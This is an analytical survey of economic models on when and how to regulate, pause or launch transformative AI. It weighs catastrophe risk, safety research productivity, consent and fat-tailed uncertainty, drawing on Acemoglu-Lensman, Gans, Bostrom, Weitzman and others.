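Houlden's planner knows the hazard and waits for it to fall, but the planner in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous. Each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. A disaster may happen, after which the new technology does serious damage wherever people use it. Only some sectors will be able to go back to the old technology.

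In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, and half the sectors using the new technology can't go back to the old one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a disaster still to come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The least vulnerable sectors therefore adopt first, and the others follow as the danger looks less likely. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up. When the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

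If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years, even though the faster technology offers larger benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and they discount future output at 4% a year. The present value of future output is then about 71 times one year's output if output grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. In the faster case, delaying the benefits by a year loses a much smaller share of the total, while permanent damage is much larger.

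The result holds only if the damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's output. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's published abstract includes this condition, which the abstract of their 2023 working paper omitted.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Spreading disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but setting it would require detailed knowledge of the harms. A regulator who knew less could still help by barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting until the risk had fallen.

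In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people survive a disaster and can then switch technologies and repair some of the damage. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so their argument for waiting applies to that risk only if people can detect the danger before the technology is able to kill everyone. They also assume that evidence arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

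### Dangers that appear only in use

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that we learn about a technology's harms whether or not we use it. He calls learning without use "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover a harm only by using the technology. Drug trials and building codes show that tests before release can work well. Such tests work less well when the harm depends on how millions of people respond, as it does with a social media algorithm.

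In his model, society chooses how widely to use a technology in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. Wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to show up before the second.

Suppose that b is 1, d is 4, and benefits in the second period count 90% as much as benefits in the first. Without any learning, society should use the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If use reveals the harm and society can stop afterwards, it should accept up to a 39% chance. At 30%, for example, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but the knowledge is worth 0.63 later. (The 39% follows from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 version, where the printed formula has a minus sign that should be a plus.)

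The answer changes if society can't reverse its choice. In Gans's model, when the chance of harm is 20%, a society that couldn't learn about the technology by using it would adopt it fully at once. A society that could learn should start at about 68% of full use, to limit how much it is stuck with. When the chance of harm is 26%, a society that couldn't learn would avoid the technology, but one that could should try it at about 47% of full use.

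| How society learns | Society can reverse its choice | Society can't reverse its choice |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Use it sooner | Optimists should slow down; some pessimists should start sooner |
| In the laboratory | No effect on early use | Optimists should slow down; no effect on pessimists |

Optimists here are people who would use the technology even if they could learn nothing more about it.

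Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* makes a similar case for general readers and favours small-scale experiments over a pause while it is still possible to limit the damage. That is good advice for job losses or misinformation, the kinds of harm that mainly concern Gans. In his model, using the technology half as much does half the damage. But a small trial of a technology that could cause extinction might do as much damage as full use, as with an engineered virus that escapes from one laboratory. Trials help with such dangers only if the accidents that serve as warnings are small enough to survive.

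Learning is also worth less if society has nothing to switch to. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs shaped early reactor designs and later designers found it hard to change course. He recommends funding several approaches to AI even while one dominates the market, so that regulators have alternatives if the dominant one proves harmful.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

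*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can learn by expanding its technology or by waiting, but it cannot scale the technology back after expanding. The regulator knows less than the company. The company also has stronger reasons to expand than society does, because it receives more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period and changes as public evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only the public evidence. Keeping the scale below its maximum has option value because bad news may arrive later and nobody can undo an expansion.

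Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result, however the company learns and whichever of the preferences they allow it has. A company that always expands to the cap follows the path the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short, it has probably seen something worrying. Since the company is so keen to expand, any danger that restrains it is serious enough for society to want restraint too.

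*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a strict quota on experiments. The newer paper shows that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive limit is the only one of the policies with the best guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway. This matters because companies may ignore a limit they expect the regulator to drop.

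The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how high the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. They also model only one company, and a rival outside the regulator's reach could defeat the policy. Their model can include safety work by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time, though more slowly at larger scales. Waiting then gives society more knowledge and a safer technology.

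### Promising safety on a deadline

A government worried about rivals can't delay indefinitely. Gan asks whether it can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline for development. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

His scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, developing an AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take another 18 months. The deadline allows 12 months beyond that, the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Without safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling.

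Researchers would have to halve that hazard almost six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take nearly three months, so the work would take about 17 months. They could finish in the available 30 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less productive than that, no policy would make it possible to keep both promises.

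Doing safety work first and then following the original path of development requires safety research to be at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At that level, customers receive no services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of initial safety work is an option, in which customers lose about 4% of that value and an 8% risk of catastrophe remains.

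Staying within the ceiling doesn't guarantee a low total risk. The ceiling allows three companies a combined hazard of about 4.9% a month, which would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The simulated plans have a much lower total risk because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on cumulative risk would be a clearer promise to the public.

The timing of a pause also matters. At the start of the scenario, the systems in use are fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so each month of safety research prevents a lot of risk. By month 16 of full-speed development, a pause that continued safety research at its usual level would increase the total risk, because the current system would already be very dangerous and little later danger would remain to prevent. Delaying the pause can still be better than pausing immediately if stronger systems make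 safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. If research productivity triples during development and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is month 9.

### When delay backfires

These models support delay only if someone uses the time well. Houlden warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research. In Gan's scenario, if that research achieves nothing, cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring researchers to work with older models raises it by 16.8 points. Both rules leave the world living with dangerous systems for longer.

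A delay can also let someone less careful launch first. Suppose a company could launch now at a 10% risk or wait until the risk is 5%, but a rival might launch first at a 20% risk. If the chance that the rival launches first is q, the total risk from waiting is 5% + 15% × q. Waiting is safer only if q is below one third. An agreement that also slowed the rival would allow a longer wait.

Finally, someone must be able to end the pause. In the earlier example of ten years of safety work, launching now was worth 180 and waiting was worth 190, before the costs of delay. If the pause became permanent, the society would get only 100, so an 11% chance of that would cancel the benefit of waiting. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo showing that even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage innovation. Patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that legal liability might be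 extended. A government could reduce the danger of a permanent pause by setting a review date and publishing what evidence would be enough to end it.

Ending a pause can be dangerous if companies have accumulated computing power in the meantime and then advance very fast. In Gan's scenario, though, this catching up can mean that a pause lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything, because the world passes quickly through the most dangerous stages. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. But Gan assumes that the risk of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If hurried advances are more dangerous, the benefit could disappear.

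### The argument over pacing AI in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, Amodei argues that slower progress in AI capabilities could give researchers another year or two to work on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions, understanding how the systems work, and testing them.

The value of that time depends heavily on how productive the research is. Suppose the transition risk is 10% and the state hazard is 0.1% a year. If safety work reduces the transition risk by 10% a year, a two-year delay lowers it to 8.2% and adds only about 0.2 percentage points of state risk. If safety work achieves less than about 1% a year, the delay makes survival less likely. In Gan's far more optimistic scenario, research removes 8.3% of all later hazard every month, but he fitted that rate to forecasters'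 judgements. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research much more productive, but he doesn't give a number.

Competition could limit the time available for learning and lowering the risk. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so if the leader alone halted for two years, the rival would probably overtake it. Amodei proposes a slowdown rather than a halt, but a long slowdown could have the same result.

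## Counting only the people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, so more than 120 million would die during a two-year delay. On the impersonal view, Bostrom's 2003 argument implies that even this loss is small compared with extinction. The person-affecting view excludes distant generations, so the only loss from extinction is the years that people now alive have left.

If humanity went extinct, the eight billion people now alive, with an average of 40 years left, would lose 320 billion years of life. If humanity could otherwise survive at its present size for a million years, the loss on the impersonal view would be about 25,000 times as large.

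In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom works out what follows if only the 320 billion years of life left to people now alive matter. This view gives everyone alive equal weight, so it isn't selfish, although a selfish person with 40 years left would get the same answers from Bostrom's basic model.

### Surgery and the go/no-go model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics often use. The patient could die in surgery, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. Whether and when to operate depends on how much longer and better life would be afterwards, and on whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

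The comparison to an operation works for individuals, who will all die, but less well for humanity, which replaces its dead and could last a very long time without the operation.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeds, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

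(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97%. The general version is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. This is the break-even rule again, with expected years of life, adjusted for quality, as the measure of value.

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
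|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. If people discount later years by 3% a year, Bostrom's middle value, the extra centuries lose most of their weight and the break-even risk falls to 44%. If life also becomes twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%.

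### How long to wait

The next model lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. If that work reduces the risk at a rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This resembles Binder's rule for humanity's survival, but the individual death rate replaces the state hazard. Bostrom's death rate is 2.5% a year. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch once it falls to about 19%. Binder's rule gave 1% for a state hazard of 0.1%.

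The table gives some of the best delays in Bostrom's model when every year of life counts equally.

| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
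| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

As with Binder's rule, the longest waits come with fairly slow safety progress, not with the fastest or the slowest.

Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time: a 3% discount rate, a doubling in the quality of life, and diminishing returns to extra years. For the last, he uses the same kind of utility function as Jones's models, but with γ measuring how fast additional *years of life* lose value. He sets γ at 0.26, a middle value from studies in health economics. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best delays are as follows.

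| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate added | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good as well | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns as well | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

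Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because most of the extra years are far away. It can shorten the wait if life after the launch is much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. With these rates of discounting and safety progress, though, people should still wait if the risk is above about 34%, however good life would become, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

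Even with diminishing returns, the people in this model would take large risks. At a γ of 0.26, someone would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Bostrom observes that few people would take such a gamble on a coin toss, and a 40% chance of death is only slightly better.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 years left, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. In reality about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the population. The rate is this low because most people now alive will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives the best time to launch as when the risk has fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the best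 wait is then about 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but it would still be years.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Researchers may learn more about safety once they have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into the time before artificial general intelligence is ready and a deliberate pause before wide deployment. In his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk by 70% a year for the first few months of the pause and by 25% over the next year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year, and finally to 2%.

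Suppose the technology is five years away, the risk today is 50%, and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until the technology arrives. The best pause in the model is then 1.3 years, which covers the two periods of fast progress, and the risk at launch is about 20%. If people could also speed up development, the best plan in the model would be to have the system ready at once, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch with a risk of about 26%. The extra risk is worth taking in the model because launching five years earlier saves everyone who would otherwise have died in that time.

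Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on the final burst of progress being just as productive after a rush. If researchers needed the five years to develop the tests they would later run on the finished system, hurrying would also make the pause less productive.

Near-finished systems might also raise death rates through new weapons or war, which would be a reason for a shorter pause, but doubling the death rate has only a modest effect in most of Bostrom's scenarios. In another version, people don't know how dangerous the system is and test it as safety work proceeds. Launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing then works better than fixing a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

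He leaves the impersonal view out of his analysis, along with what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether digital minds have moral status. The models also assume that someone controls the launch date, which nobody does. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and much of his practical advice concerns how pauses can go wrong. For example, an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, and enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerous concentration of power. He finds it less risky for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, though a lead of a few months allows only a short one.

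### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date varies from person to person. If every year of life counts equally and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch formula gives these results for a risk that starts at 50%.

| Years of life left | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

If the only choice were to launch now or never, all three would accept a risk above 95%. They disagree about timing because the youngest have time to wait for a safer launch, while most people with only ten years left would die before it came.

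Bostrom also considers a prioritarian view, on which benefits to badly off people count for more. This usually favours an earlier launch, because people who are ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and those near death can't wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom reports that poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap in remaining life expectancy with rich countries but don't close it.

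Age is harder to fit into this view. Bostrom argues against treating the young as worse off because they have lived for fewer years. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

A life might instead be complete at about 70, with later years adding little. This would favour a much later launch, since the old would have little left to gain and the young could lose their chance of a full life. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems less valuable today mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still value life at 80, but we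 can infer little from it about how much they would value their five-hundredth year.

All these comparisons assume that success benefits everyone. Suppose instead that only a tenth of the population received the treatments and lived for 1,400 years, while everyone else still had 40 years left. The average would be 176 years, and the go/no-go model would still justify a risk of up to 77%, even though nine-tenths of the people would risk their lives and gain nothing. Bostrom mentions that the country that leads development might gain more than others, but sets such questions aside.

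### If the long lives come another way, or not at all

Longer lives account for nearly all of the acceptable risk here, as they did for most of it in Jones's model. If a successful launch left life expectancy at 40 years and made life twice as good, the break-even risk would be 50% instead of 97%.

As in Jones's model, the acceptable risk also falls if ordinary medical research could lengthen lives without the dangerous technology. If a person had a 20% chance of reaching a 1,400-year life expectancy that way, the break-even risk for a launch now would fall to 78%, and a 50% chance would lower it to 49%.

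Bostrom examines what happens if death rates fall sharply before the launch. In the scenario with a five-year approach and a 50% risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate and a higher initial risk, it can exceed 20 years. He adds that merely expecting the medical breakthrough could justify a longer wait. If people expected a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main tables show the best delays for people who have no other hope of living much longer. He has since agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile.

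### What people care about besides their own years

People who exist now also care about what happens after they die. They want their children to have good lives, their country to survive and their work to be useful. A calculation based on their years of life leaves out these wishes, even though the person-affecting view counts the people who have them.

Bostrom discusses the part of this problem that involves concern for people already alive. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. His argument doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue, because there is no opposing wish for it to end that would offset it.

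Even modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 50% today and safety work reduces it by 10% a year. On Bostrom's original assumptions, people maximise their life expectancy, at about 910 years, by launching after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 20 years and launch with a risk of 6%.

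The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the whole approach. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, not a survey result, but he is right that Bostrom's figures come from assumptions about what people should want and not from asking them about this choice. He also accuses Bostrom of giving himself an easy way to deflect criticism, because Bostrom can reply to anyone alarmed by the conclusions that they merely follow from the person-affecting view. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later.

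Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own. He treats it as one part of a more complex morality and thinks it useful to study the parts separately. He also believes that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Both claims are reasonable, but a government can care much less about future people than present ones and still care whether humanity goes extinct. Governments plan, for example, for nuclear waste to remain safely buried long after today's voters have died.

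*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* argues that extinction through AI differs from extinction through an asteroid, which would also prevent any later civilisation from arising. AI systems might outlast the people they killed and build a civilisation of their own. If their lives had value, an impersonal utilitarian would have to count them, so the loss could be smaller than in the asteroid case. The person-affecting view counts neither these successors nor the lost human generations.

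### A chance that everyone dies

In a footnote, Bostrom says his risk figure can be read as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400-year lives. Few people would agree to kill 97% of humanity to benefit the remaining 3%, so critics ask why the gamble should be any more acceptable.

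Bostrom has answered that the go/no-go model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He suggests that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. The lottery would also leave some people with far longer lives than others, while the gamble treats everyone alike.

These differences are real, but they don't all favour the gamble. The lottery would leave about 240 million survivors, roughly as many people as lived on Earth two thousand years ago, and they could rebuild. So anyone who cares at all about later generations has a reason to think the gamble worse than the lottery. A company that launches a system it believes will probably kill everyone is also doing more than letting technology advance.

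Jones noted the same equivalence for a 10% risk and conceded that many people instinctively feel extinction is worse. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a related intuition in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Those who chose the last two regarded extinction as uniquely bad, because they thought losing the last 20% of people was worse than losing the first 80%. Other groups answered altered versions of the question.

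| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| Participants are told to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors would go on to build a very good, long-lasting future | 77% |

Most people apparently focus on the immediate deaths unless something directs their attention to the future. This weakens the idea that people automatically see extinction as a special kind of loss, although many do once they think about the future it would prevent.

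The other 77% in the first group may still have given extinction some extra weight. Someone who thinks extinction is 1.5 times as bad as the deaths it involves could still choose the first difference, because choosing the second requires a weight of at least 1.6. A weight of exactly 1.6 would reduce the break-even risk in Bostrom's go/no-go model from 97% to about 96%, or from 44% to 33% with a 3% discount rate. The participants also compared outcomes that were sure to happen, so the results don't measure how large a *chance* of extinction they would accept.

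### Who may impose the risk

A comment published beneath Bostrom's paper criticises his comparison to surgery because the planner in it would decide when to operate without consulting the patient. A surgeon has to ask before operating, even if they believe the operation is in the patient's interest. Launching a dangerous technology would expose all eight billion people to the risk, including those who refuse.

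Haggstrom says that Bostrom ignores consent entirely. Haggstrom grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. But if 60% of the world agreed, the other 3.2 billion people would still face the risk against their will. A hospital would not operate on a patient without the patient's consent just because most of the ward had voted for it.

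Supporters of an early launch can reply that dying people have not agreed to wait. But people ordinarily have a much stronger claim not to be killed than to receive a treatment that endangers everyone else. A dying patient may choose a risky operation for himself, for example, but can't demand that the whole ward have it too.

Without some rule about consent, the decision will probably fall to whoever can launch first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival would rationally accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Better safety techniques could therefore increase the risk of extinction, by making a launch attractive to someone who would otherwise have waited. Bostrom also worries about the opposite failure, in which each new group in charge postpones the launch again because its members are young and healthy enough to prefer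 waiting decades.

Cowen's near-absolute rights might settle some of these cases, if they cover risks of death. They can't forbid every risk, since driving or running a power station puts strangers in some danger. But a right against being killed would give little protection if it allowed someone to impose a 20% chance of death on everybody for the sake of faster growth. The usual justifications for imposing risks on strangers would not apply either. Drivers share small risks that they can reduce, and they can compensate the people they injure, but nobody would be left to compensate after extinction.

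Such a right would therefore forbid large gambles meant only to make people richer, even below the break-even risk. It would probably also forbid the same gambles for longer lives, unless the people at risk agreed to them. The case is different if standing still is likely to end in extinction. In Cowen's example of killing one baby to stop aliens from destroying the Earth, even a serious wrong is permissible because everyone would otherwise die. By that reasoning, a government might be permitted to impose a transition risk on people who had not agreed to it, but only to escape a greater danger of extinction that it had no safer way to remove.

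## When the probability of catastrophe is itself unknown

Before a government exposes people to one danger to save them from another, it has to know which is greater. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can estimate the probability of extinction this way, because people who look back will always find that humanity has survived so far, whether the annual risk of extinction was 0.01% or 1%.

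The record would be too short even without that problem. At a hazard of 3.7% a year, civilisation would have a 5% chance of surviving 80 years. Surviving eight decades with nuclear weapons therefore doesn't firmly rule out a hazard that would more likely than not end civilisation within 20 years. Researchers can use the survival of other mammals as evidence about natural dangers, but not about dangers that only humans create, such as engineered viruses.

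### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) worked out how this kind of ignorance affects an expected-value calculation. His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting any climate damage. An extra unit of future consumption is worth C^(−γ), which rises steeply as people get poorer.

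Suppose that the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with mean μ and a known spread s. The expected value of the extra unit, ignoring discounting, is then

exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²)

This is finite, because a bell curve makes terrible outcomes so rare that they hardly affect the average. But we have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, so there is always some chance that it is much larger than our estimate. Averaging over all the possible values of s turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails, so extreme outcomes are much more likely.

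The theorem depends on harm growing faster than probability shrinks as disasters get larger. Suppose that doubling the size of a fall in log consumption makes it a thousand times less likely. A fall of 10 units leaves people with about 1/22,000 of today's consumption, and a fall of 20 leaves them with about 1/485,000,000. If γ is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 485 million times as much after the larger fall as after the smaller one. The larger fall therefore adds far more to the expected value of that extra unit, despite being a thousand times less likely. Each further doubling adds even more, so the total is infinite.

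More observations make the tail thinner, but expected marginal utility stays infinite after any finite number of them. Taken literally, the result implies that people should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption in the future. If relative risk aversion, γ, is above 1, expected utility is also minus infinity. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), it can stay finite, because log consumption may still have a finite average.

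Weitzman applied the theorem to climate change. From 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, he estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude" but argued that their crudeness makes them harder to ignore. Analysts who leave out extreme warming because its probability is small and uncertain treat that probability as exactly zero.

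### Putting a limit on the loss

The climate economist William Nordhaus agrees in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010) explains that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as fat tails. Someone who can lose only her house, for example, has a finite expected loss however fat the tail is.

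In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that his mathematical form was somewhat arbitrary and that other forms had roughly similar implications. He later wrote in a symposium that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

Jones's models give death a utility of zero, so the expected loss from extinction is finite, whatever its probability. The infinite loss comes instead from survivors in extreme poverty. With γ = 2, Jones's formula puts the utility of the very poor below that of death, with no lower limit. Utility is 6 at today's consumption but −93 at a hundredth of it.

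Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor on consumption, at which life is worth no more than death. The floor depends on λ, the value of what people would lose as a multiple of their consumption. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). To avoid a probability q of losing everything, people should be willing to give up a share of consumption equal to

qλ/(1 + qλ)

The middle column below shows this share for a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The last column shows the highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption, which is 1/(1 + λ).

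| Value of what people would lose (λ) | Worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% risk | Highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% of consumption | 14% |
| 100 | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |

The six is Jones's figure for the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. The hundred is Weitzman's rough figure for a whole life, and the thousand is his illustration for civilisation or life on Earth. These figures measure different things, but the table shows how much the result depends on which one is used. Making the loss finite removes the infinity, but the loss can still be very large. Its size depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure for a whole civilisation.

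An infinite loss would not have helped a government much anyway, because if both going ahead and holding back carry fat-tailed risks, both are infinitely bad and the calculation can't rank them. The Kelly criterion has the same problem when every option might end in ruin. Weitzman asks whether his principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and admits he has no full answer. He also asks how the tail risk of climate change compares with those of possible remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

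He judged case by case how much people already know. Astronomers, for example, have evidence about asteroid orbits and past collisions. He was also fairly relaxed about genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tested countless combinations of genes. From such examples he concluded that synthetic biology was better understood than climate change. But natural selection offers much less reassurance about a virus designed to kill people.

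### Averaging over the possibilities

When the loss is finite, the break-even rule still works with an uncertain probability. For a single gamble, only the average probability matters. If the risk of a transition is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, someone who maximises expected value should treat it like a known risk of 10%.

The average forecast is easy to underestimate. Suppose nine forecasters put the risk that a transition ends civilisation at 0.1% and one puts it at 20%. The median forecast is 0.1%, but the average is about 2.1%. Someone who trusts all ten equally should use the average, which comes almost entirely from the one pessimist.

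The chance of surviving many years doesn't depend only on the average hazard. Suppose the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, and stays the same forever. The chance of surviving a century is 90% in the first case and 14% in the second, so the overall chance is 52%. Using the average hazard of 1.05% a year would give only 35%.

| Length of time | Survival if the hazard is 0.1% or 2% | Survival if the hazard is 1.05% |
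|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| 100 years | 52% | 35% |
| 500 years | 30% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 years | 18% | 0.003% |

The gap grows because the worlds that last are mostly the safer ones. Among worlds that survive the first century, 87% have the lower hazard, so the average hazard falls from 1.05% a year to about 0.35%. The expected length of the future is 525 years, compared with 95 years if the hazard were known to be 1.05%. A planner who used that initial average would therefore greatly underestimate how much a gamble could destroy.

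When the best policy changes sharply with the hazard, uncertainty about the hazard can also make an intermediate policy best. With logarithmic utility, the society in Jones's model runs its boom for 40 years if the hazard is 1% but never starts it if the hazard is 2%. If the two hazards were equally likely, and the society had to choose the length of the boom in advance, the best choice would be about seven and a half years.

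### Faster science and engineered viruses

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, applies this kind of reasoning to a real choice, whether to speed up scientific research. The danger in his model is that small groups may become able, perhaps around 2038, to engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. He calls the period that follows the "time of perils", a narrower use of the phrase than Sagan's or Ord's.

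Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. Without the pause, people eventually become richer and healthier, but the time of perils begins a year sooner. He assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and that the technology takes another 54 to benefit the average person, whereas an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks. He also discounts the future by 2% a year because historical trends may stop being a useful guide.

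A simple version of the model involves a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. Both would live through the time of perils, and each has a lifetime utility of U. An extra year of that danger, with a yearly chance d of dying, costs the family 2dU. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the year of science. If higher income raises the grandchild's lifetime utility by a share x, and better health raises it by a share y, the benefit is roughly (x + y)U. The break-even danger is therefore

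d* = (x + y)/2

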